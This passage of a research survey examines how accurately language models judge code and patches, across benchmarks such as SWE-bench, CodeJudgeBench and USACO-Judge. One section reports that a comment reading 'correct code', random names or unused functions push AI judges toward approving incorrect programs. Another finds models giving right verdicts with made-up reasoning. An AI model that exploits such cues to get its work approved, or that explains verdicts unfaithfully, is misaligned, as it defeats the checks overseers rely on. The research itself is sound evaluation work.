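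Execution was more useful for checking rejections. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* describes a filter that runs a reviewer's proposed correction beside the original code. The filter lowered average false rejection on HumanEval from 55% to 16%, while false acceptance rose by one or two percentage points for most models. Farrag found that the released version loaded the MBPP tests but never called them, so every function that loaded passed, including 252 buggy ones. With the tests working, the filter overturned about a third of the current models' false rejections. Many of the remaining rejections were justified. In 64 cases, the original and the correction gave different outputs on a valid input, and the task description supported the correction in 57 and the original in 2.

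### Choosing between two programs

A strict reviewer and a lenient one can be equally good at telling correct code from incorrect code. One way to measure that ability separately from strictness is to show a model two programs, say that one is better, and ask which. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models this way. Each pair contained one attempt that passed all the tests and one that failed, both written by strong models for recent programming-contest problems.

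Models that write out long reasoning before answering did far better than those that don't. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct program 82% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 79%, compared with 58% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 53% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Guessing would give 50%. Even the better models were sometimes inconsistent, and swapping the order of the two programs changed some models' accuracy by up to 14 points.

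These figures can't be converted into false-acceptance rates, because the judge only has to choose the better of two programs, not decide whether either is good enough. Jiang and colleagues also asked ten models to score each program on its own, from 1 to 5, and about half the pairs tied. A model that can tell two programs apart side by side may therefore miss the difference when it sees each one alone, which is how a reviewer sees a single patch.

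Pairs written by stronger models were harder to judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 90% of pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 73% of those it had written itself. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a similar drop, from 87% to 69%, so Gemini's blindness to its own mistakes can't fully explain the result. The result fits the argument that stronger models leave subtler errors, but harder problems could also explain it. A problem entered the benchmark only if the model writing the solutions had produced both correct and incorrect ones, so a stronger model's pairs tend to come from harder problems. Gu and colleagues had found no clear difference between counterfeits from stronger and weaker models.

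### Contest programs with real failures

*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on single programs that nobody had deliberately broken. Its benchmark, USACO-Judge, has 900 programs that five language models and five people wrote for problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad. A third pass all the official tests, and the rest range from near-total failures to programs that score above 80%. The study also used 1,046 programs from UOJ, an online contest site, that had passed the site's standard tests before another user found an input that made them fail.

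A reviewer that rejected everything would get a perfect score on the UOJ set. Deng and colleagues therefore asked the models for an input that would break each program the models rejected, and ran the program on that input. The table shows results from when the models only read the code. Its first two columns cover the harder USACO problems and are calculated from the precision and recall the study reports.

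| Reviewer | USACO: incorrect programs approved | USACO: correct programs not approved | UOJ: faulty programs rejected | UOJ: faulty programs broken by the model's input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4% | 20% | 90% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3% | 32% | 76% | 67% |
| GLM-5.2 | 8% | 30% | 77% | 57% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 25% | 31% | 69% | 31% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13% | 75% | 88% | 11% |

Qwen rejected almost as many of the faulty UOJ programs as GPT-5.5 did, but it produced a working counterexample for only 11% of them. It also failed to approve three-quarters of the correct USACO programs, so its rejections mostly reflected a tendency to reject programs whether or not they were correct. GPT-5.5 produced a working counterexample for 77% of the faulty UOJ programs without running any code, although every one had passed the site's standard tests.

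Contest problems are well suited to review by reading, however, because their hidden tests rarely depend on an unstated requirement. The problems state the input limits and the required output exactly so that thousands of strangers can solve them.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than their headline results suggest, because they used different models and different kinds of incorrect program. Planted bugs appear to be much easier to catch than the mistakes models make themselves.

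In Crupi and colleagues' study, GPT-4-turbo rejected programs with planted bugs more often than ordinary incorrect programs. The researchers took 332 correct programs that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5 had approved, and used a tool to introduce a bug into each through a small random change. Both models rejected at least 88% of the altered programs, so GPT-4-turbo approved at most 12% of them, compared with 50% of the ordinary incorrect programs in Java and 35% in Python.

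This comparison slightly overstates the models' ability. Crupi and colleagues also rewrote each program without changing its behaviour, for instance by renaming a variable, and GPT-4-turbo rejected 21% of the Java versions and 36% of the Python ones. Some of its rejections of planted bugs were probably also inconsistent judgements and not real detections. It had also judged these programs correctly before, so they may have been easier than average. Neither effect seems large enough to explain the whole difference.

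Gemini 2.0 Flash provides a second comparison, across studies. On HumanEval programs with planted bugs, using the verdict-only prompt, it approved 74% of correct programs and 9% of buggy ones. On the pairs in CodeJudgeBench, it did little better than chance. The CodeJudgeBench problems are also harder, so the type of bug can't explain the whole gap. It may still contribute, because a planted bug changes an otherwise correct program and may clash with the code around it, whereas a program that a model writes from a misunderstanding of the problem can be consistent throughout.

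Recent models' low false acceptance is partly due to the models themselves, not only to easy bugs. GPT-5.5 approved only 4% of the incorrect USACO programs, whose bugs were not planted. Farrag cites a similar result for circuit designs from RTLReview-Bench, another 2026 benchmark. Eleven of twelve current models missed at most 3.5% of the buggy designs, though the twelve models' rejection rates for correct designs ranged from 2% to 59%.

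The effect of the prompt is harder to judge. Crupi and colleagues tried four prompts, and GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the tests stayed low under all of them. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, the prompt greatly changed the balance between false acceptance and false rejection, but false rejection was already the larger problem when the models gave only a verdict. So prompts can strengthen a model's tendency to accept or reject code, but they probably didn't create the difference between the early and late studies.

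Even recent models lean towards acceptance on some questions about code. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) tested 14 models on whether programs had particular properties, such as always terminating or never causing a numeric overflow. The models missed 1,069 violations and raised 148 false alarms. This ratio of about seven to one depends partly on how many of the properties were actually violated, but the paper interprets the results as showing that the models were systematically too optimistic.

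## Experiments on patches to real repositories

Current models rarely approve incorrect versions of short programs. Patches to real projects are harder to judge, because a few changed lines may depend on code in other files, and the issue seldom describes everything the tests check. A model reviewer's accuracy also depends heavily on what the experimenter shows it. One reviewer that saw the developers' fix and the grading tests judged 93% of patches correctly. Recent models that saw only the issue, the code and the patch have typically approved between 40% and 80% of incorrect patches.

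### Equivalence modulo tests

Ugare and Chandra, who reported the Django crash, asked their reviewer whether pairs of patches for the same bug were *equivalent modulo tests*, meaning that both patches get the same result on each of the repository's fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. When one patch passes every test, calling the pair equivalent amounts to approving the other.

The reviewer could read the code and the tests but not run them, and Ugare and Chandra compared two prompts. One let the model reason freely before it answered yes or no. The other gave it a template to fill in:

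1. The definition of equivalence modulo tests.
2. Premises, stating which files each patch changes and how, and what behaviour the tests check.
3. For each relevant test, a claim that it will pass or fail with the first patch, a trace of the execution to support the claim, and the same for the second patch.
4. Edge cases, but only those that the actual tests exercise.
5. Either a counterexample, meaning a test that gives different results for the two patches, or an argument that none exists.
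6. A conclusion based on the definition.

They call this semi-formal reasoning. The completed template is ordinary prose that no program checks, so the model can still fill it in wrongly. But writing a trace is hard without looking up the functions involved. In one Django task, a patch left out a change to the code that handles user sessions. The model missed the consequence when it reasoned freely, but with the template it found the session tests that would fail.

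### Results on hard pairs

The first experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people had screened for fairness. Ugare and Chandra paired patches that different coding agents had written for the same bug. They selected 170 difficult pairs because most random pairs are easy to tell apart. These included pairs that looked alike but in which only one patch passed the tests. In the equivalent pairs, both patches passed. The reviewer was Claude Opus 4.5.

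| Prompt | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on equivalent pairs | Accuracy on non-equivalent pairs | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free reasoning | 78.2% | 78.0% | 78.6% | 10.1 |
| Template | 88.8% | 93.0% | 82.9% | 28.2 |

These percentages correspond to 100 equivalent pairs and 70 non-equivalent ones. The template reduced errors from 37 to 19, but 15 of the 18 errors it removed were on equivalent pairs. The model called 15 non-equivalent pairs equivalent without the template and 12 with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

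The template therefore mainly reduced false rejections. One likely reason is that a model reasoning freely may object to any difference in behaviour, while the template limits its objections to differences that a test would detect. A reviewer has to see the tests to apply that limit.

### Checking patches against the reference fix

The second experiment was closer to ordinary review. Ugare and Chandra randomly sampled 100 correct and 100 incorrect patches written by a coding agent that used Gemini 3 Pro. The reviewer had to decide whether each patch was equivalent to the developers' fix.

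| Reviewer | Method | Accuracy | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Text similarity to the reference fix | 73% | – |
| Sonnet 4.5 | One prompt with the issue and both patches | 80.0% | 1 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | One prompt, plus the full changed files | 82.0% | 1 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Exploring the repository, free reasoning | 84.5% | 20.7 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Exploring the repository, template | 91.5% | 43.2 |
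| Opus 4.5 | One prompt with the issue and both patches | 86.0% | 1 |
| Opus 4.5 | One prompt, plus the full changed files | 87.5% | 1 |
| Opus 4.5 | Exploring the repository, free reasoning | 87.0% | 19.7 |
| Opus 4.5 | Exploring the repository, template | 93.0% | 37.8 |

The text-similarity figure is a best case because Ugare and Chandra chose the cut-off that worked best on these same 200 patches. Access to the repository alone helped Opus little, but adding the template reduced its errors from 26 to 14.

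The model that scored 93% had both the reference fix and the test code, so it only had to predict whether the patch would pass. The figure doesn't measure how accurate a reviewer would be without them. The setup suits Ugare and Chandra's intended use, cheaper feedback for training coding models on tasks that already come with a fix and tests.

### Predicting the tests one at a time

Seeing the tests does not guarantee good predictions. In *Large Language Model Critics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Code Changes*, Yadavally, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) showed Claude 3 Opus a patch and one hidden test, and asked whether the test would pass. They repeated this for every new test and predicted that the patch would succeed only if the model predicted that all of them would pass. The patches came from a coding agent that had solved 31% of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench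 with simple fixes.

The model predicted 84.8% of individual test results correctly. About 85% of the tests passed, so always predicting "pass" would have been about as accurate. The model recognised only about a tenth of the tests that failed.

For whole patches, Yadavally and colleagues report 71.4% accuracy when the model had the tests and 35.3% when it had only the issue and the patch. The two figures don't seem to use the same labels for which patches succeeded. The accuracy, precision and recall reported with the tests are consistent only if about 69% of the patches count as successes. Without the tests, the share is 31%, which matches the agent's recorded success rate. Approving every patch would therefore score 69% in the first case and 31% in the second, and the model did only slightly better in each.

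The same figures imply that the model approved 91% of incorrect patches when it was given only the issue and 82% when it was given the tests one by one. It best separated correct patches from incorrect ones when it compared each patch with the reference fix, approving 77% of the correct patches and 39% of the incorrect ones. The model is old, so these rates are weak evidence about current reviewers. But they show why accuracy alone is a poor measure when most of the answers are the same.

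### Reviewers without the fix or the tests

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) ran the experiment closest to everyday review in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* They gave three Claude 5.5 models the issue, the Django repository and a patch, but withheld the official fix and the grading tests. The models could run code and write their own tests, so they had more to work with than a reviewer who only reads the code.

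Shen and colleagues chose incorrect patches that are especially hard to catch. All of them passed the original SWE-bench Verified tests, and nearly all failed SWE-ABS, a stronger test set derived from the official fixes. After the reviews, the researchers rechecked the labels on all 90 patches and changed 11, leaving 55 incorrect and 35 correct.

At the high effort setting, which makes a model do more work before answering, Opus approved 45% of the incorrect patches, Sonnet 49% and Haiku 51%. At low effort the rates were 67%, 65% and 78%. The models rejected correct patches much less often. Opus rejected 6% of them at every setting, and no model rejected more than 20%.

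Many of these false acceptances may be defensible. Shen and colleagues had a model judge whether the issue required the behaviour that each failing test checked. It judged that 6 of the 55 incorrect patches broke a stated requirement and that 32 failed tests that went beyond the issue. Another 14 were unclear, and the other 3 failed no tests. At high effort, Opus approved 1 of the 6, 17 of the 32 and 7 of the 14 unclear patches. Six patches are too few for a reliable rate, and no person checked the model's judgements, but the results suggest that much of the 45% false acceptance rate comes from incomplete specifications.

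Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, instead used ordinary failures, meaning patches that failed the benchmark's original tests. The judges saw the repository's name, the issue and the patch, but could not open any files. Li collected patches for 250 issues from 35 versions of mini-SWE-agent, a simple program that lets a language model work on a repository through a command line. For the median version, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini each approved 66% of incorrect patches, while GPT-6 Sol approved 40%. GPT-6 Sol also rejected more correct patches, 22% compared with 10% for Gemini and 13% for GPT-5 mini.

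Overly strict tests explain less of this result. Li had another model, GPT-5.5, review 175 failed patches that most of the judges had approved. It was given the official fix and the tests, but not the test results, and judged 41 of the patches (23%) correct. Adjusting for such cases lowered the judges' average false-acceptance rates by only two to four percentage points. GPT-5.5 may have judged too few patches correct because it could see the tests. The patches also differ from those in the Django experiment, where all the incorrect patches had already passed the original tests.

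Li also added the coding agent's closing message to the prompt. Agents often end by saying they have fixed the bug, which might sway a reviewer, but including the message had no detectable effect on false acceptance.

### Picking the best of several patches

Some experiments ask the reviewer to choose among several patches for the same issue. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored the repository and wrote a checklist for each issue without seeing the fix or the hidden tests. GPT-5 then scored 16 patches against the checklist, and the patch with the highest score was selected.

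When the weak model Qwen3-32B wrote the patches, a random choice was correct 22.6% of the time, and a perfect choice would have been correct 51.4%. GPT-5 reached 37.1% when it saw only the issue and the patch, and 40.6% with the checklist, so knowledge of the repository seems to help a little, though the checklist also involved a second model. Comparing the patches with a fix written by Sonnet gave 35.0%, slightly worse than using no reference, which suggests that a reference fix is useful mainly because it is known to be right.

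Choosing among patches has less room to improve results when the models writing them are strong. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among three attempts by different recent models. The attempts were correct 76.1% of the time on average, and Gemini's choices were correct 78.2% of the time. A perfect chooser would have reached 84.4%. Gemini therefore captured about a quarter of the possible improvement, while the checklist captured more than 60% with Qwen3-32B.

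### Results by what the reviewer saw

The next table arranges the main results by the information available to the reviewer. Some studies report AUC, the chance that a scorer ranks a random correct patch above a random incorrect one, where 0.5 is equal to guessing. One row comes from *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which tested four untrained models as a baseline for its own trained scorer.

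| Seen besides the patch | Study and reviewer | Patches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference fix, tests, repository | Ugare and Chandra, Opus 4.5 with template | 200, half correct | 93% accuracy |
| Issue, reference fix | Ugare and Chandra, Opus 4.5, one prompt | The same 200 | 86% accuracy |
| Issue, reference fix | Zeng and colleagues, four models | 776, half correct | AUC 0.69–0.76 on SWE-bench Verified, 0.59–0.64 on Multi-SWE-bench Flash |
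| Reference fix | Yadavally and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus | 300, 31% correct | False acceptance 39%, false rejection 23% |
| Tests, one at a time | Yadavally and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus | Same agent, different answer key | False acceptance 82%, false rejection 5% |
| Issue, repository, ability to run code | Shen and colleagues, Opus 5.5 at high effort | 90 that passed the original tests | False acceptance 45%, false rejection 6% |
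| Issue, checklist based on the repository | Raghavendra and colleagues, GPT-5 | Attempts by Qwen3-32B | AUC 0.89 |
| Issue | Li, three models | 8,743 from 35 agent versions | False acceptance 40–66%, false rejection 10–22% |
| Issue | Yadavally and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus | 300, 31% correct | False acceptance 91%, false rejection 6% |

The rows differ in more than the information given to the reviewer. Two studies provided both the issue and the reference fix, but one got 86% accuracy and the other got an AUC of at most 0.76. For a judge that only answers yes or no on a balanced sample, AUC equals accuracy, so the gap is about ten points. The studies used different models and patches, and either difference could explain the gap.

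The checklist's AUC of 0.89 is higher than both, although its graders had no reference fix. Qwen3-32B's mistakes were probably easier to spot. The measure also compares patches across different issues, so a scorer gets some credit just for telling easy issues from hard ones.

### Remembered fixes

SWE-bench tasks come from public projects, so a model's training data may include the official fix. A reviewer model that has memorized the fix can compare a patch against it even when the experimenter withholds it. Ugare and Chandra acknowledge that this could inflate their accuracy figures. They argue that their comparison between prompts is less affected, because they tested both prompts on the same model.

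To measure how much Opus 5.5 had memorized, Shen and colleagues gave it only the text of each issue and asked it to write the official fix. It reproduced 67% of the changed lines that did not already appear in the issue, and for 38 of 67 issues it reproduced all such lines.

Recalling the fix did not seem to make Opus a better reviewer. At high effort, it approved 57% of incorrect patches for issues whose fix it fully recalled and 31% for issues whose fix it partly recalled. It may have approved patches because they resembled the fix it recalled, without checking the differences. The fully recalled issues may also have been harder to review. Each group contained fewer than 30 incorrect patches, and a second recall test would have put some of them in the other group.

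All four untrained models that Zeng and colleagues tested did worse on Multi-SWE-bench Flash, which covers other programming languages, than on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.4's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.60. Either the less familiar tasks or the change of language could explain the drop.

### What a balanced sample hides

When half the patches are correct, guessing scores 50%, so accuracy is easy to interpret, but it doesn't show which kind of error the reviewer makes. Ugare and Chandra give only overall accuracy for their 200 patches, so the 14 errors at 93% could all be false acceptances or all be false rejections. If the same reviewer then received nine incorrect patches for every correct one, 56% of its approvals would be wrong in the first case and none in the second.

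The share of approved patches that are correct also depends on the mix of correct and incorrect patches reviewed. Shen and colleagues estimate that 16.7% of the Django patches that pass the original tests are incorrect. With that mix, 91.2% of the patches that Opus approves at high effort are correct, compared with 83.3% of all the patches. If half the patches were incorrect, 67.5% of the approved patches would be correct.

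False acceptance also depends on which agent wrote the patch, a difference that a sample from a single coding agent can't show. Across the 35 agent versions that Li studied, Gemini's false acceptance rate ranged from 7.5% to 95%. When Li compared failed patches for the same issues, the judges approved those from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. They also approved more of the stronger agents' correct patches, but that increase was smaller. The same pattern appeared in eight versions of another coding agent, OpenHands. The selection argument predicts this pattern, though the agents differed in many ways besides ability.

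Such a judge can report an improvement that the tests do not show. One change to an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely changed its success rate on the tests, which fell by 0.4 points. The success rate rose by 8 points when GPT-5 mini was the judge and by 9.6 points when GPT-6 Sol was.

The judges also approved failed patches more often on issues that few other agents had solved. As coding agents improve, more of their failures will be patches by strong agents for hard issues, the kind Li's judges were most likely to approve.

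## Where the reviewer's reasoning goes wrong

A false-acceptance rate shows how often a reviewer approves incorrect code, but not where its reasoning failed. To find the causes, some researchers change one feature of the code and measure whether the model's answer changes, which can establish a cause. Others read a sample of wrong verdicts and sort them by apparent error. This second method can cover realistic patches, but it depends on the reader's judgement, and the model's written explanation may not reflect how it reached its verdict.

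### Predicting what the code was meant to do

Gu and colleagues tested whether models could predict what the counterfeit programs do, separately from whether they could judge the programs' correctness. They gave a model a program and one input and asked for the program's output. They removed the problem description but left function names and some comments, and they told the model to follow the code as written, even if it was wrong.

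One of the programs should check that every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket. It begins like this:

```
def correct_bracketing(brackets: str):
    if ")" in brackets:
        return False
```

Given the string `()`, the program immediately returns `False` because the string contains a closing bracket. GPT-4 noticed the closing bracket but reasoned that the program would continue because an opening bracket came first. A correct bracket checker would continue, but this code makes no exception for a closing bracket that follows an opening one.

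On inputs that exposed a bug, CodeLlama 34B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and GPT-3.5 often gave the output of a correct program, sometimes more often than the output of the program they were shown. GPT-4 did so much less often, but still in a sizable number of cases.

This comparison has two weaknesses. Inputs that expose a bug may be harder to work through than other inputs. And when a program returns only true or false, any wrong prediction matches the correct program's output.

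Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues avoided both problems in a later experiment, reported in *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning* (2025). They kept the input fixed and made one small change to the program, such as replacing `<` with `<=` or `continue` with `break`. They used only changes that altered the output without causing a crash. They counted how often a model predicted the original program's output for the changed program, excluding programs that return true or false. The table shows the results for common list functions, such as sorting and searching.

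| Model | Original program: correct | Altered program: correct | Altered program: gave the original's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 91.7% | 37.3% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 99.6% | 73.4% | 26.1% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 80.1% | 16.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 100% | 95.7% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 98.2% | 0.6% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 99.9% | 0.0% |

Yang and colleagues repeated the test on programs assembled at random from basic list operations. DeepSeek-Coder 33B was right about 46% of the time on these programs, whether or not they had been altered, and gave the other version's output in only 8% of cases. So the model went wrong when the code closely resembled something familiar, not because the small changes were especially hard to notice. But the familiar functions also had descriptive names, such as `binary_search`, while the random ones had names like `f1`, so it is unclear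 from this experiment whether the code or the name misled the model.

The last three models in the table are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. By early 2025, these models had almost stopped making this mistake. They could still identify the usual version. When Yang and colleagues showed o3-mini both versions and asked which one it was more confident about, it chose the original 97% of the time.

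This cause has the strongest evidence of the five discussed here, because researchers changed the code and found that models still predicted the behavior of the familiar version. Recent models have also overcome it more clearly than the other four, at least on short programs. This is consistent with the low rate at which current reviewers accept planted bugs. Neither experiment tested patches to large projects, where the reviewer also sees an issue describing what the code should do.

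Checking every step of a written explanation can expose the mistake. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 correctly wrote that Python's `zip` function stops at the end of the shorter list, then gave an answer that included an element beyond that point. A reader who skims the explanation may miss this contradiction because the final answer is what a correct program would give.

### Calls that the reviewer doesn't follow

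In the Django crash, the reviewer assumed `format` was Python's built-in function and never looked for another definition. Ugare and Chandra found similar errors even in reviews that used their template, which tells the model to trace the execution of each test. They examined the cases that Claude Opus 4.5 still got wrong when it compared patches with the developers' fix, and described three kinds of failure but didn't count how often each occurred.

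Sometimes the model assumed what a function did instead of following the call, despite the instructions. Sometimes it guessed how an outside library behaved from its function names. And sometimes it noticed a real difference between the two patches but wrongly decided that it wouldn't affect any test.

The model guessed about libraries partly because Ugare and Chandra had not installed the projects' dependencies, which meant it could not always read the library's source code. A reviewer with a complete installation could read that code. The other two failures occurred even though the relevant code was available.

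The template can also test whether incomplete tracing causes false acceptance. If it does, making the model trace more should reduce false acceptance. On the hard pairs, however, the template hardly changed how often the model called non-equivalent patches equivalent. Either incomplete tracing is not the main problem, or the template didn't make the model trace completely. The remaining errors support the second explanation, since they typically involved a path the model hadn't followed or an assertion (the line in a test that states the expected result) it had overlooked. But that evidence comes from reading cases, not from the experiment, which doesn't establish the cause by itself.

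When Ugare and Chandra gave Opus 4.5 a failing Java test and asked it to find the bug, it similarly tended to miss bugs in classes that the test doesn't call directly. For example, one test calls a CSV parser, but the bug is in a separate class that holds the parser's settings. The template helped a little here too. With it, the model's top five guesses covered every faulty location for 48% of a sample of 90 bugs, up from 43%.

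More tracing doesn't guarantee a better answer. In a set of questions about how code behaves, the model carefully traced five functions and found an input that seemed to cause trouble. It missed that later code already handled that input, and gave a confident wrong answer.

A reader can catch some of these failures in the written trace. If the model dismisses a difference, the trace still mentions it, so someone else can reconsider it. If the model assumes what a function does, a careful reader may notice that nothing in the trace supports the claim. But if the model never opens a relevant file, the explanation can look complete, and only someone who knows about the file will see what is missing.

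### Requirements that the reviewer misses or excuses

A reviewer can predict the program's behaviour correctly and still approve it because it misreads the specification. Crupi and colleagues looked for such cases by hand. They took 15 false acceptances from each of their eight models and labelled the apparent reason for each:

- In 37%, the judge didn't catch wrong behaviour, such as a missing check for empty values that the description had asked for.
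- In 32%, the judge didn't know that a correct solution had to use particular objects or functions from the surrounding project.
- In the 27% already mentioned, the description was ambiguous.

The most common reason for false rejections, at 33%, was that the judge had made something up. It criticised a statement that wasn't in the code, or reported a feature as missing when the code had it. In another 19%, the judge misinterpreted what a statement does.

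These percentages are a rough guide. The category "Uncaught wrong behaviour" describes the program's fault rather than why the judge missed it. The sample also weights the weakest models as heavily as the strongest, and a model that approves nearly everything may have no particular reason for approving any one program.

The judges did about as badly on functions that needed no outside code, so the 32% figure shows how reading cases can mislead. In some of those cases, the missing context may have made the code harder to judge without causing the wrong verdict.

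Gu and colleagues' examples show in more detail how a judge misses a requirement. One problem asks for the average of all the whole numbers from `n` to `m`, rounded and converted to binary. The description gives several examples, including that `rounded_avg(1, 5)` should return `"0b11"`. A model approved this program:

```
def rounded_avg(n, m):
    if n > m:
        return -1
    return bin(round((m + n) / 2))[2:]
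```

For the inputs 1 and 5, the program works as follows:

1. `(m + n) / 2` gives 3.0, which is the correct average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.
2. `round` turns this into 3.
3. `bin` converts 3 to the text `"0b11"`, where `0b` is Python's usual mark for a binary number.
4. `[2:]` removes the first two characters and leaves `"11"`.

The program returns `"11"` where the example requires `"0b11"`. A reviewer that checks the code only against the written instructions will find nothing wrong, because 11 is 3 in binary and only the examples show the `0b` prefix. But the reviewer was given those examples, whereas it can't see a requirement that exists only in a hidden test.

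Judges also find faults and then excuse them. One program had to return the largest number below `n` that divides `n` evenly. Its loop tries every candidate from `n - 1` down to 2 but not 1, so for a prime number such as 7 it returns nothing instead of 1. The judge noticed that the program returns nothing when `n` is 0 or 1, decided that such inputs didn't matter, and declared the program correct for every larger number. In another case, GPT-4 pointed out that a program recognised only lowercase consonants, then approved it on the assumption that the input would always be lowercase, even though the program failed one of the examples in the problem description.

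Opus 4.5 did much the same thing two years later when it found differences between patches and dismissed them. Reviewers have to dismiss some differences, because a reviewer that objected to every conceivable input would reject nearly all working code. The error is deciding that an input is irrelevant without checking the specification or the tests.

A model may overlook a requirement when reviewing code even if it can apply that requirement when writing code. GPT-3.5 approved a bracket checker that only compared the number of opening and closing brackets, and so would accept `><`. When Gu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to write the function, it correctly required the closing bracket to come after the opening one.

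All of this evidence comes from reading cases. Neither study varied how clearly a requirement was stated to test whether the judge would then notice the bug. A written explanation usually reveals a fault the judge excused, because the judge describes the fault first, but it may hide a requirement the judge missed. One problem required the program to ignore negative numbers and non-integers, and the program didn't fully do so. The judge wrote that it did, repeating the requirement as if it described the code.

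### Comments and names that change the verdict

Some features of a program don't affect what it does but still affect a reviewer's verdict. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, using 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect human-written solution per problem. They removed all existing comments, then made one change at a time that left the program's behaviour the same. Judges saw the problem and the program, and reasoned step by step before giving a verdict.

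The table shows the false-acceptance rates for Python, calculated from the judges' accuracy on incorrect programs.

| Change to the program | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 36.5% | 19.3% | 16.5% |
| Comment reading "correct code" | 49.0% | 48.2% | 34.7% | 41.9% |
| Comment crediting an expert | 39.2% | 39.8% | 18.7% | 16.5% |
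| Variables renamed to 24 random letters | 44.6% | 48.2% | 31.0% | 18.1% |
| One unused function added | 32.8% | 43.2% | 19.8% | 17.2% |
| Comment crediting a beginner | 29.0% | 32.2% | 13.2% | 15.1% |
| Comments that misdescribe the code | 17.5% | 23.5% | 14.5% | 7.0% |

The comment "correct code" most consistently pushed the judges toward approval. It raised false acceptance by 7 to 25 percentage points across these four judges and the C++, Python, Java and JavaScript programs. Crediting the code to an expert made little difference.

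The "correct code" comment also made judges approve more of the correct programs, so its main effect was to make them more lenient. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been rejecting many correct Python programs, so its overall accuracy rose slightly, from 72% to 74%. But its approvals became weaker evidence that a program was correct. An approval multiplied the odds of correctness by 3.3 without the comment and by only 2.4 with it.

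Comments that misdescribed the code had the opposite effect and caused the largest errors for GPT-4o. Its approval of correct Java programs fell from 86.5% to 59.8%.

It is harder to explain why random variable names made these judges more likely to approve a program, since such names make it harder for people to read. In another test of Gemini 2.0 Flash, names of two or more random letters increased approval, and longer names increased it more. Adding eight unused functions raised the model's false acceptance rate from 36.5% to 53.4%. Moon and colleagues suggest that models may treat long names and extra code as signs of sophistication. Another possibility is that the code is harder for the judge to follow, so it can't identify a fault and approves the code. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

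Asking Gemini to write test cases before judging weakened the effect of the "correct code" comment, which then raised false acceptance by 6.7 points instead of 11.7. Gemini also became stricter in general, approving 64% of the unaltered correct programs, down from 80%.

Moon and colleagues changed only the cue, so their experiment is strong evidence that surface features cause these judges to accept incorrect code. But none of the judges is newer than Gemini 2.0 Flash, and newer models may be less easily swayed. For example, the coding agents' closing messages didn't detectably sway Li's newer judges. Those messages were separate from the code, though, so the two experiments didn't test quite the same thing.

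A reader can't tell from a single explanation whether the comment changed the judge's verdict, even if the judge mentions the comment. To find out, someone has to remove the comment and ask again.

### Correct verdicts with flawed reasoning

A reviewer can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. Such a verdict still raises measured accuracy. For example, Ugare and Chandra graded only the final yes or no, and they acknowledge that the model might sometimes have been right through flawed reasoning.

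*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) studies faulty reasoning in models that look for security vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. In one example, a program releases the memory that holds a cache entry and then reads the entry's name to write a log message. Reading memory after releasing it is a serious bug called a use-after-free. The model correctly called the program vulnerable, but it blamed an earlier call to `cache_remove` because an out-of-date comment beside the call said that it removed the entry. The function only removes a key from an index. A developer who trusted the explanation would try to fix the wrong line. A second model that checked the explanation was misled by the same comment.

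To find such errors on a large scale, Hu and colleagues had six models fill in a structured record instead of writing freely. Each model had to list the relevant variables and operations, show how each operation changed the memory state along each path through the code, and then give its verdict. A mostly automatic checker compared each record with the source code and looked for contradictions within the record.

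| Error in the record | Records with a correct verdict | Records with an incorrect verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing variables, operations or starting states | 51% | 48% |
| Undeclared path | 23% | 22% |
| Missing step | 31% | 31% |
| Wrong change of state | 39% | 39% |
| Verdict inconsistent with the rest of the record | 64% | 59% |

The models' recorded reasoning contained errors about as often when the verdict was correct as when it was incorrect. If that reasoning had determined the verdicts, we would expect more errors when the verdict was incorrect. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models were largely reacting to code that looked dangerous and then inventing a justification. They also compared vulnerable functions with their repaired versions, and in 57% of 777 pairs, the model's verdict was inconsistent with the rest of its record for both versions.

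The checker may also be counting errors that don't matter. A model may omit one pointer from its record and still reason soundly about another. If many of the flagged errors were of this kind, they would be equally common in the reasoning for correct and incorrect verdicts even if the models reasoned well. The comparison is also observational, since Hu and colleagues didn't correct a model's reasoning to see whether its verdict changed.

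These models erred more often towards rejection than acceptance. Of 1,468 functions, all six models wrongly flagged the same 103 safe ones and missed the same 37 vulnerable ones. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about false acceptance. But it shows that a correct verdict is weak evidence that the model understood the code, so a reviewer that rejects one bad patch may approve another with the same underlying fault.

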